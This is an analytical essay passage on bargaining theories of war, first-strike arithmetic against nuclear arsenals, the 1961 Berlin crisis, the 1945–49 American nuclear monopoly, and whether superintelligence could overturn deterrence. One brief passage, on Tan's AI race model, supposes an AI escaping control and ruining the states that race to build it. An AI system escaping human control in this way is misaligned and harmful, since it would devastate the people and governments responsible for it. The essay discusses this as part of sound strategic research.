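An advantage to striking first can have this effect between states. Suppose A wins with probability 0.99 if it attacks first but only 0.60 if B does. A will refrain from attacking only if its share is at least 0.99 − *cA*, and B only if A's share is at most 0.60 + *cB*. If the combined costs are below 0.39, no division of the prize gives both sides a reason to hold back, even though they agree about the odds and both would prefer many of these divisions to war. Fearon doubts that this alone often causes wars. European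 leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same military technology. He thinks first-strike advantages probably narrow the range of workable deals instead, which makes other problems harder to solve.

Another commitment problem arises when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought the Winter War.

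A demand for disarmament makes this problem acute. Suppose A's costs are 0.30 only because B could retaliate, and would be 0.02 if B had no weapons. While B is armed, it may be able to keep 0.31 of whatever else the two dispute. Once it has disarmed, it can count on only 0.03. So even if A asks only for B's weapons, B has to consider what A could demand afterwards.

Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing of his three explanations for war. Two princes cannot both sit on one throne, but governments can usually compensate the loser with money or concessions on other issues. Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Two states could draw lots for the throne, each with the same chance of getting it as in a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. The commitment problem is that the loser of the draw might fight anyway. When one side is almost certain to win a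 war, the other will usually prefer giving up the whole prize to fighting for it, so a settlement does not require divisible stakes.

### Large, rapid shifts in power

A state that expects to become much weaker may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon argues that such preventive attacks result from a commitment problem. Even if the declining state does not expect its rival to attack later, it may fear the peace terms it will have to accept once the rival is stronger. The rising state would like to avoid a war now by promising generous terms, but it will have no reason to keep the promise later.

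Powell worked out how large the shift in power has to be. In his model, the two states divide benefits worth 1 every year, and war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of them. A state that wins with probability *p* can therefore secure an average of *p*(1 − *d*) a year by fighting. Let *R* be the total value, over all future years, of what the rising state can secure by fighting now, and *R*′ the value of what it can secure by fighting next year. Let *D* be the value of what the declining state can secure by fighting now, and *T* the value of all the benefits together. The discount factor δ, a number below 1, converts next year's values into this year's. The states cannot avoid war if

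δ*R*′ − *R* > *T* − (*R* + *D*).

The left side is the growth in the rising state's power in one period. The right side is what would remain if each state received exactly what it could get by fighting now, which is the amount they save by keeping the peace. War follows when the left side is larger.

A simpler version applies if the rising state's chance of winning goes up once, by an amount Δ, and both states care almost as much about the future as about the present. The condition is then

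Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

Suppose the rising state has a 0.50 chance of winning this year and a 0.99 chance from next year on, so that Δ is 0.49. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the left side is 0.49 × 0.8 = 0.392, which exceeds 0.2, so the declining state attacks. It can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 a year by fighting now. If it waits, the rising state can expect 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 a year by fighting from next year on and will never accept less, which leaves at most 0.208 a year for the declining state. Even getting everything in the first year would not make up for the declining state's long-term loss.

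If war would destroy two-fifths of the benefits, the declining state would get 0.30 a year by fighting now and could get up to 0.406 by waiting, so peace is possible. With a shift of this size, peace becomes possible when the share of the benefits that war would destroy, *d*, is above about 0.33.

This example assumes that war is equally destructive in both years, which Powell's general condition does not require. Suppose instead that a war now would destroy two-fifths of the benefits, but that the rising state's new weapons would let it win next year while destroying only 2 per cent. It could then secure 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97 a year, by fighting. The declining state could expect at most 0.03 from waiting and 0.30 from attacking now, so it would attack. The same shift in the odds left room for peace when victory next year would be as destructive as victory now. A rival that expects to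 face an OSA therefore has more reason to attack early than one that expects to face only a DSA.

The rising state may be able to prevent an attack by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A promise of restraint from a state about to build superintelligence would be harder to trust, because it would leave that state's new strength intact.

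Powell's condition also assumes that both states can foresee the shift in power and neither can stop it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts come from military programmes that a government chooses to start. If a rival could see such a programme perfectly, its threat of preventive war would deter the government from starting it, and there would be peace. War becomes a danger when a state might hide its programme, because a rival may then attack without conclusive evidence, as the United States did in Iraq. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the assumption that states know how power will shift. In its model, states estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, and commitment problems still cause wars, but less often than in earlier models.

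### Leaders, mistakes and the cost of peace

Fearon treats each state as a single actor that bears the costs of its own decisions. He acknowledges that leaders often enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, and he considers this very important in practice. If a war would cost A 0.30 but its leader feels only a tenth of that, the leader will reject any offer below 0.96. A settlement is still possible, but A's costs now give B little protection.

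Leaders who gain personally from war are a greater danger. Powell describes a governing faction that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins. Suppose whoever governs keeps 90 per cent of the country's benefits, and the faction's chance of staying in power is 50 per cent in peace and 90 per cent if it wins a war. If B surrenders the whole prize, the faction can expect half of it. If the faction fights instead, with a 99 per cent chance of winning and a fifth of the prize destroyed, it can expect about 65 per cent of the original prize, so no concession by B can prevent war. In Powell's model, a higher chance of victory makes this kind of war more likely. Leaders' interests can also favour peace. A president who expected to lose office if one city were destroyed might be more cautious than the country's interests required.

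The model also depends on what leaders expect a war to cost. If A expects costs of 0.02 but the true costs are 0.30, it will turn down an offer of 0.90 and fight a war worth 0.69. Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, argues that bargaining theory leaves out, among other things, the cost of governing a defeated country. He argues that the Bush administration judged the invasion of Iraq by whether it would remove Saddam Hussein and ignored the anarchy that might follow. Debs and Monteiro reply that the war could have happened without such mistakes, because low expected costs and uncertainty about Iraq's weapons were enough to make an invasion rational. Their reply does not explain why leaders expected the costs to be low.

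The assumption of risk neutrality matters less. States that dislike risk have even more reason to settle, though states that enjoy it might refuse. For example, if B valued each share of the prize by its square, it would want a tenth of the prize in exchange for a 1 per cent chance of winning all of it. Fearon thinks that few leaders have been like this, possibly excepting Hitler. Powell answers that even gamblers would prefer a lottery with the same odds and no destruction, if they could trust each other to accept the result. A dislike of risk can also make war look worse to the likely winner, because if *cA* includes a small chance of an enormous loss, a cautious government should give that risk more weight than the average damage would suggest.

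Finally, Fearon's basic model leaves out the cost of keeping the peace. States may have to spend heavily on deterrence every year, whereas a victor could stop spending. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States into war or dictatorship. Powell shows that if armaments take up 20 per cent of two states' combined resources and war would destroy 15 per cent, at least one will prefer to fight. The two states could avoid both costs by disarming together, but each would have to trust the other not to rearm in secret.

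## Retaliation after a nearly successful first strike

A state that is sure to win a war may still settle if fighting would do it too much harm. When its rival has nuclear weapons, most of that harm may come from the few warheads that a first strike misses. The residual retaliation risk is the chance that the rival uses those warheads, together with the expected damage if it does. A state that could destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons might have a DSA over it. To have an OSA, it would also have to make this risk negligible.

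### How many warheads would survive

Suppose a country has 300 nuclear warheads and an attacker has a 0.99 chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, three warheads survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, so the victim has about a 95 per cent chance of having at least one warhead left to retaliate with.

If the victim has *N* warheads and the attacker destroys each with probability *q*, an average of *N*(1 − *q*) survive, and the chance that none survives is *q*ᴺ. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 300, the attacker needs *q* to be about 0.99965, which means missing only one warhead in about 2,850. For a 99 per cent chance, it can miss only one in about 30,000. The victim can make this harder by building more weapons, since doubling the arsenal squares the chance that none survives. If *q* is 0.99, going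 from 300 warheads to 600 cuts that chance from 5 per cent to about 0.25 per cent.

Missile defence helps the attacker by stopping some of the surviving warheads. If it intercepts 90 per cent of them, an average of 0.3 get through instead of three, and the chance that none get through rises from 5 to 74 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require intercepting about 96.5 per cent of them. Against an undamaged force of 300 warheads, a defence that intercepts 90 per cent would let 30 through. Missile defence is therefore far more useful to a state that has struck first than to one that is waiting for an attack.

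In practice the outcomes are not independent. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that one submarine could carry up to 200 warheads. Suppose that 200 of the 300 warheads are on a single submarine, which the attacker has a 0.99 chance of sinking, and that the other 100 are at separate sites on land. The average number of surviving warheads is still three, but the chance that none survives is now 36 per cent. There is also a 1 per cent chance that 200 or more survive, which was practically impossible when the outcomes were independent. In the extreme case, the whole arsenal depends on one command network, which the attacker has a 0.99 chance of disabling.

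| 300 warheads, each with a 0.99 chance of being stopped by the first strike | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through | Chance that 200 or more get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outcomes | 3 | 5% | Practically zero |
| Independent outcomes, and missile defence intercepts 90% of survivors | 0.3 | 74% | Practically zero |
| 200 warheads on one submarine, 100 at separate sites | 3 | 36% | 1% |
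| All 300 depend on one command network | 3 | 99% | 1% |

Correlation therefore makes complete success more likely, but it also makes failure worse. An attacker that looked only at the average number of survivors would miss both effects.

Errors in the attacker's intelligence are also correlated. Suppose the attacker can destroy every weapon it knows about, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has hidden 20 more. Its chance of complete success is 90 per cent, and more accurate weapons cannot raise it. The attacker would also struggle to estimate that 10 per cent, because finding no sign of hidden weapons may mean either that there are none or that the enemy has hidden them well.

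### How much the prize must be worth

David Tan, a finance researcher, gives a formula for when a first strike is worth the risk. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, mainly studies the race to build AGI, and uses a nuclear standoff as a contrast. Let *V* be the value of the prize, π the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, *D* the cost of the catastrophe if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of the investment, which the attacker pays either way. Tan assumes that a state that waits will survive, and gives waiting a value of zero. Attacking is then better than waiting if

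π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* > 0,

and the smallest prize that would justify an attack is

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 1,000. If π, the strike's chance of success, is 0.9, the prize must be worth at least 112. The threshold falls to about 11 when π is 0.99 and to about 2 when it is 0.999. As π approaches 1, (1 − π)*D* approaches zero and the threshold approaches *I*, so even a state certain to escape retaliation would need a prize worth more than its other costs.

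Tan describes *I* as a sunk cost. A government that has already built its forces should count only what it still stands to lose, such as the trade that a war would interrupt. An OSA requires these costs to be negligible and π to be very close to 1.

Tan's formula also assumes that an attacker that suffers retaliation does not get the prize, but a state with a DSA might win and still lose a city. If the attacker gets *V* in either case, the threshold is *I* + (1 − π)*D*, without the division by π. This makes little difference when π is 0.99, but when π is only 0.05, as in the example with 300 independent warheads, it lowers the threshold from about 19,000 to 951. The formula also simplifies *D* to a single number, although three surviving warheads would do far less damage than 200.

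The most important assumption is that waiting is safe. Waiting is not safe in Tan's AI race, because an AI that escaped control would ruin both the state that built it and its rival. Each state faces this harm, *D*, whether it leads or follows, so *D* cannot deter either from racing. In some cases, both states therefore race even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range of cases the "suicide region".

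Something similar can happen in a nuclear crisis. If a government believes that waiting carries a probability *w* of suffering *D* anyway, its threshold for attacking becomes

(*I* + (1 − π − *w*)*D*)/π.

With π at 0.99, a *w* of only 0.005 cuts the threshold from about 11 to about 6. If *w* reaches 0.01, *D* no longer affects the threshold. A government that would never accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in peacetime might accept it in a crisis, when waiting seems just as dangerous.

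### A first-strike plan for Berlin

In the summer of 1961, the Soviet Union demanded a settlement that would have changed the status of West Berlin, and American officials had to consider how to respond if fighting broke out there. Under their nuclear war plan, SIOP-62, the United States could send about 3,400 weapons against military bases and cities. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected the full attack to kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union alone. Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, thought so large an attack was bound to alert the Soviet Union and bring retaliation against American and European cities.

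Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, sketched a much smaller surprise attack. He counted 88 aiming points: 46 for the home bases of Soviet bombers, 26 for the bases they would stage through on the way to the United States, and 16 for intercontinental missile sites. He calculated that 41 bombers could hit the first targets, with no more than fifteen minutes between the first and last bombs. The United States would send 55, to allow for losing a quarter of them on the way. He expected the raid to kill fewer than a million people, and perhaps about 500,000. The United States would hold back most of its weapons and threaten Soviet cities with them, to deter Soviet leaders from using whatever they had left.

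Kaysen acknowledged the plan's weaknesses. He called the figure for losses "quite arbitrary" and noted that there might be more missile sites than he had counted, some bombers might already be in the air, and Soviet submarines might be in position to fire. Some weapons might escape no matter how well the crews flew. He still saw "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success", and thought the raid should be compared with both SIOP-62 and doing nothing.

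Kaysen estimated the full Soviet long-range force at between 1,000 and 2,000 megatons. If only 1 per cent of that had reached the United States, it would have equalled ten to twenty of the one-megaton bombs he assumed Soviet bombers carried. The first wave would also not have targeted the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe, so America's allies would have borne much of the remaining risk.

The plan also depended on surprise during a crisis that gave the Soviet Union good reason to be alert. That September, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told President Kennedy that Soviet missile crews on routine standby might need three hours to launch, but that crews on alert, with their missiles already fuelled, would need only five to ten minutes (Burr 2001, *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*). Some crews on alert could have fired before the last American bombs fell.

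Kennedy asked his commanders whether a limited first strike was feasible. General Thomas Power, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, doubted the latest intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union had only about 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles. He wanted to resume spy flights to look for more. He also advised that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had found the key targets. In terms of the threshold, Power argued that a high *w* could justify an attack but doubted that π was as high as the intelligence suggested.

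Lemnitzer defended the existing plan and, in Burr's reading, tacitly rejected Kaysen's alternative. Khrushchev dropped his deadline in October, so Kennedy never had to choose. The American Prospect (1994) published the record of a July 1961 meeting and concluded that some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently expected America's missile lead to be large enough for a successful first strike in late 1963.

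### How few bombs count as a disaster

McGeorge Bundy was Kennedy's national security adviser and Kaysen's superior during the Berlin crisis. His 1969 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *To Cap the Volcano*, argued that analysts who discussed "acceptable" losses of tens of millions had lost touch with how political leaders think. Any real leader, he wrote, would recognise in advance that a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb on one of the country's own cities was a catastrophic blunder. He wrote that ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond anything in history, and that a hundred on a hundred cities was unthinkable.

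By this standard, most nearly successful first strikes are failures. The average of three survivors in the example above would fall between a catastrophic blunder and a disaster beyond history, and the ten to twenty megatons left after a 99 per cent effective version of Kaysen's raid could be worse. The standard is Bundy's judgement about leaders rather than a calculation, and he had watched one leader handle both the Berlin crisis and the Cuban missile crisis.

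His claim is most convincing when the alternative to attacking is peace. It is weaker when a leader expects to lose cities anyway, the case Power had in mind. Winter-Levy describes a lasting disagreement about how much limiting the damage matters. The dominant view among academics is that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States, so being able to destroy the other nine-tenths means little. American policy has long been guided by the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a government should limit the damage if it can. Both views can be right, because the ability to save eighteen cities could matter greatly in a war that had already begun and still be a terrible reason to start one.

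### Models of attacks on Russia and China

The Soviet collapse revived interest in first strikes because Russia could no longer afford to maintain its forces as before. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled an American surprise attack on Russia's long-range nuclear weapons. They assumed that Russian forces were on peacetime alert, with most submarines in port and most mobile missiles in their garrisons, and used public estimates of how accurate and reliable American weapons were. They found that the United States had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The result held if American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate than assumed, if only 70 per cent of them worked, or if Russian silos were 50 per cent harder to destroy.

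The result can hold despite such poor reliability because an attacker can aim several weapons at each target. If each works 70 per cent of the time, four of them give a 99.2 per cent chance that at least one will work. To reach the 99.965 per cent needed in the earlier example, the attacker would have to aim seven at every target, or 2,100 at 300 targets. Extra weapons help only when weapons fail for unrelated reasons, so they would not help if all seven were aimed at an empty garrison.

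Lieber and Press acknowledged that a real attack would involve many uncertainties and might fail. They tested different levels of American weapon performance, but Russia's behaviour at the time is a more serious source of doubt. In a crisis, Russia could send submarines to sea and disperse its mobile missiles, or launch some of its weapons on warning of an attack. A surprise attack is most likely to succeed in peacetime, but that is also when a government has the least reason to risk one. Lieber and Press also argued that even a modest missile defence might cope with the few weapons that survived a first strike, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that seventeen years later they repeated their warning about the end of mutual assured destruction.

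For decades, China had a much smaller nuclear arsenal than Russia. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese political scientist Wu Riqiang used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate whether China's forces would survive a first strike. He concluded that China's ability to retaliate had never been assured and still was not. China seemed to have relied instead on what he called first-strike uncertainty. An attacker might think it would probably destroy all of China's nuclear weapons but could not be sure, and Chinese leaders believed this doubt would be enough to deter it.

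Wu's finding supports Bundy, since a small and vulnerable force seems to have been thought good enough. But the finding is not strong evidence that such a force would always deter an attack, because nobody knows whether the United States would have attacked China if it had been certain of success. Wu also had to estimate capabilities that both governments keep secret. China has since stopped relying on so small a force. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that its arsenal grew from about 320 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025.

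### Superiority as leverage

A state might benefit from nuclear superiority without launching a strike, if the threat of one made its rival give way. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) that this happens. In a crisis between nuclear powers, each side can raise the risk of war in the hope that the other will back down first. A state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a higher risk.

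Suppose the dispute is worth 10 units to each side, and a nuclear war would do 100 units of harm to the stronger state and 500 to the weaker one. The stronger state should back down only if the risk of war exceeds 10 per cent, while the weaker should back down once it exceeds 2 per cent. Kroenig tested this idea on 52 observations of pairs of states in nuclear crises and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way.

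Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached the opposite conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published in the same issue. They examined more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 to use force unless another state changed its behaviour. Nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than others. Sechser and Fuhrmann argued that such a threat works best when the state making it could take what it wants by force, or would suffer little from carrying out the threat. Nuclear weapons are bad for seizing things intact, and even the winner would suffer greatly from using them.

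Kroenig studied which states prevailed in crises, including those that successfully defended what they already had, while Sechser and Fuhrmann studied only demands for change. Superiority could help a state defend what it has without helping it force a change. Kroenig's sample is also smaller than it looks, because each crisis appears at least twice, once from each side, and the same few countries appear repeatedly.

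By Kroenig's own logic, the weaker state can also win if it cares more about the dispute. In the example, if the dispute threatens the weaker state's survival and is worth 100 to it, that state can tolerate a 20 per cent risk of war, twice as much as its opponent. James Fearon makes a similar argument in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. He compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

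We can learn little from this about a state that could disarm its rival almost completely, because no government in Kroenig's data or in Sechser and Fuhrmann's is known to have had that ability against another nuclear power with a substantial arsenal. On Sechser and Fuhrmann's account, however, a state's threats would be more credible the less it stood to lose by carrying them out. A state with an OSA could therefore expect to get much more by threatening a strike than a state whose DSA left it exposed to even a few warheads.

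### Whether AI could remove the risk

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". *Against racing to AGI* quotes this passage as the essence of the case for racing. Aschenbrenner thought the advantage would probably let its holder destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang likewise warn that a state controlling a superintelligence might develop a weapon that overturned nuclear deterrence.

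Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, described three broad ways a state could try to prevent retaliation. The state could find and destroy all the enemy's weapons, disable the networks that carry the order to launch them, or shoot down whatever the enemy fired. AI might help with each, for instance by combining data from many sensors or finding flaws in software.

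Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most detailed recent case that a first strike could succeed, arguing that disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side with missiles can always overwhelm the defender by building more. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the interceptor might cost $100,000, and building more missiles would become a losing strategy. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. A rival without comparable AI would still pay the old prices, so it could not keep up by building more weapons.

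This is a serious objection to the assumption that retaliating will always be cheaper than preventing retaliation, but it is a weaker argument that the risk of retaliation would disappear. Lower costs let an attacker buy more sensors and interceptors, which raises *q* and stops more of the surviving weapons. They do not guarantee that the attacker knows about every weapon, or that its defences will work against an attack they have never faced.

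Fearon argues that a disarming strike would require thousands of steps to go right at nearly the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. However intelligent an AI was, it would have no data from earlier attempts to estimate the chance of success. The victim could also use decoys, move its weapons to random locations, isolate its command systems from outside networks and find ways of delivering weapons that missile defence does not cover. Fearon concludes that AI is unlikely to give any state high confidence in a first strike against well-protected forces.

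A small increase in confidence can greatly lower the threshold for attacking. In the earlier example, raising π from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced the prize needed to justify an attack from about 11 to about 2. A leader would have to trust an AI to tell these two probabilities apart for an operation that no one had tried. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept an AI's assurance that it had found all of China's weapons, let alone act on it.

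It is less certain how far intelligence can make up for missing information. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon draws on, argues that combining the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts the fears of Hendrycks and his co-authors with another of Geist's ideas, that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" by making deception more effective. According to a commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point, AI is likely to help not only those who look for weapons but also those who hide them, for example by producing fake images or underwater drones that imitate submarines.

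Fearon's argument casts more doubt on whether an attacker could be certain of preventing retaliation than on whether it could greatly reduce the damage. He accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed if the victim did not change its forces. If a strike left the victim with three warheads instead of thirty, retaliation would still be a catastrophe by Bundy's standard, but a leader who already expected a nuclear war might find the strike tempting. Fearon thinks a planned peacetime attack is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

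Much therefore depends on whether the victim has time to adapt. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) argues that AI can already track many mobile targets, but that no technological advantage lasts long because rivals copy it or find a counter. Even a brief advantage, however, could last long enough for one attack. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, so AI could find weaknesses faster than a government could fix them. They recommend preparing many different means of retaliation, since one breakthrough is unlikely to defeat them all.

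Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention some much quicker countermeasures, such as netting over roads, decoys and driving mobile launchers faster, none of which requires advanced AI. They expect the victim to notice and have time to respond if an attacker fills the oceans with sensors or builds a huge missile defence. The most dangerous case is a sudden improvement in how well a state analyses the intelligence it already collects, because its rival might see no sign of the change.

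Delaney's estimate that dozens of warheads might survive is a judgement rather than the output of a model, but it is plausible. If an attacker destroyed 95 per cent of an arsenal of 600 warheads, 30 would survive. Even at 99 per cent, six would survive on average. To reduce the risk enough to have an OSA, the attacker would need to do far better than this and know that it had done so.

A threatened state can also make it more likely that its surviving weapons will be fired. Britain's submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built the Perimeter system to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed. North Korea announced in 2022 that an attack on its nuclear command would trigger an automatic strike. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states that are less confident they could retaliate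 are more likely to adopt AI in ways that could lead to escalation at machine speed. A state that seemed close to being able to disarm its rivals could therefore face a greater risk of nuclear war, including accidental war, before it had decided whether to attack.

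## The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. In between, no country could have answered an American nuclear attack in kind, so any serious harm from a first strike would have had to come from another source. This makes the period the best historical test of whether a country with a reliable advantage can also win without serious harm. Pimpale calls the early Cold War a close analogue to being the first to build superintelligence.

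Bostrom thought the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in these years. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article that closely follows a chapter of his book, describes two ways the country might have turned that advantage into a singleton. It could have built up its arsenal, threatened the Soviet Union and, if the threat failed, destroyed the Soviet capacity to make nuclear weapons. Or it could have used its monopoly to create a world government that would stop anyone else from building nuclear weapons.

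### Few bombs and fewer bombers

The American arsenal was tiny until 1948. The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

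The entire 1949 stockpile had about the explosive power of four one-megaton bombs, the size Kaysen later assumed Soviet bombers carried. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher bomb counts, including 32 for 1947 and 235 for 1949, but they show the same late and rapid growth.

For most of the period, the bombs were not ready to use. When the new Atomic Energy Commission reported to President Truman in April 1947, the United States probably had enough parts for seven bombs, and none was fully assembled. According to the historian David Rosenberg, 39 men needed about two days to assemble one. Each bomb weighed about 10,000 pounds, so crews had to lower it into a pit, roll the aircraft over it and hoist it into the bomb bay. Through 1948, by Rosenberg's count, only about 30 bombers could carry one, all at a single base in New Mexico. By January 1949, according to the website Weapons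 and Warfare, there were more than 120 such aircraft and six assembly teams. Most of these bombers could not reach Soviet cities from the United States, so the war plans relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and Okinawa.

Secrecy hid these limits even from the war planners. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012) describes the first joint war plan, from 1946, which called for dropping 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities. The planners had no reliable information about the stockpile, which held nine bombs. In 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the law that had put nuclear weapons under civilian control, complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces his speech.

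By 1949 American war plans were closer to what the military could carry out. Under TROJAN, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved that January, the Air Force would drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities, including eight on Moscow and seven on Leningrad. The first 20 to 25 would fall by the ninth day of the war. The Joint Chiefs thought that the existing stockpile and two months' production would supply enough bombs. OFFTACKLE, which replaced TROJAN in December 1949, called for 292 bombs in the first three months.

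### Would the Soviet Union have surrendered?

James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, doubted that air power alone could win a war. In October 1948 he asked the Joint Chiefs how the planned air offensive would affect the Soviet war effort. They gave the question to six officers from the three services under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) concluded that the offensive by itself would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor critically weaken its leaders' hold on the population.

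Harmon's committee reached this conclusion on favourable assumptions. The Joint Chiefs had told it to assume that every bomb in TROJAN would get through, and it assumed that half would land within 3,000 feet of their aiming points. On that basis, the bombs would kill up to 2.7 million people, cause another 4 million casualties and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently. The committee expected most Soviet citizens to conclude that their government had been right about its enemies, and to fight harder.

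The bombing would also do little at first to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe and the Middle East. The army would weaken later, mainly from lack of fuel, because the bombing had a good chance of wrecking about three-quarters of Soviet oil-refining capacity and all production of high-octane aviation fuel. How soon the army weakened would depend on how much fuel the Soviet Union had stored, which the committee did not know.

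The Joint Chiefs generally accepted these conclusions, but regarded the psychological ones as only informed opinion. But the committee had a precedent in Germany, which had maintained and even increased its production of essential war materials under Allied bombing until 1944. A commenter on Katja Grace's guide to *Superintelligence* adds that the Soviet Union itself recovered from losing a very large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942.

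Some bombers would have failed to reach their targets. In February 1950 a Pentagon evaluation group estimated that, if the Air Force fixed certain shortages, 70 to 85 per cent of the bombers carrying atomic bombs would drop them in the target areas. It expected the Air Force to lose about 30 per cent of its bombers on night raids and 50 per cent on day raids. According to the Harmon committee's table, if only half of TROJAN's bombs had arrived, they would have killed about 1.5 million people and affected at most 18 per cent of industry.

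An attack was even less certain to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. The committee noted that American intelligence knew too little about the Soviet atomic programme to choose targets for any of the bombs reserved for it. There was also no evidence that bombing the 70 cities would destroy much of the programme by accident. The advocates of preventive war wanted above all to keep the Soviet Union from becoming a nuclear power, and the American lead could not reliably achieve that.

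The lead was much better suited to winning a long war. Harmon and colleagues called the advantages of using the bomb early "transcending", because nothing else could do such serious damage so quickly and because early use would save Allied lives later. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's April 1950 policy paper calling for rapid rearmament, judged that American atomic strength could probably "open the road to victory in a long war". A DSA requires a negligible chance of failing, so a high chance of winning eventually did not make the forces of 1949 a DSA.

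The United States might have acquired a decisive strategic advantage by trying harder. It built only seven bombs in 1946 and four in 1947, and Truman held the defence budget for the 1951 fiscal year to about $13 billion. Louis Johnson, who succeeded Forrestal, justified such limits by calling a sound economy "one of our primary military assets". The United States had chosen a low level of spending, which gave it a low chance of success. Bostrom's scenario begins with an all-out effort to build up the arsenal, so the small stockpile does not refute it. But that effort would have taken time, and the country did not have 1,169 weapons until 1953, four years after the monopoly ended.

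### The price of a war without nuclear retaliation

The Soviet Union could not bomb American cities with atomic weapons, but it could occupy the countries that the United States wanted to protect. Planners working on PINCHER, a series of studies begun in 1946, expected 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from Soviet allies to face 17 Western ones. Under HALFMOON, a 1948 plan, American and allied troops in Germany would fall back to the Rhine and then retreat to French and Italian ports for evacuation. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the Navy, objected to a similar plan because it would let the Soviet Union use Western Europe's people and industry against the United States.

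Retaking Western Europe would have meant another land war like the Second World War. OFFTACKLE estimated that this would take 41 American divisions and 63 tactical air groups, and that they could not land until at least two years into the war. In 1949 the Munitions Board, which planned industrial mobilisation, examined another two-year plan and found that by the end the country would be short 4.2 million workers and soldiers.

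The Soviet Union therefore could not prevent an American attack, but it could punish one by overrunning Western Europe, much as it could later punish one with nuclear weapons. Europeans would have borne most of the suffering, but General Eisenhower, then advising the Joint Chiefs, told planners in February 1949 that losing the region would have disastrous long-term effects on American interests. An American government that wanted free and prosperous allies had much more to lose from the war than one that cared only about its own cities.

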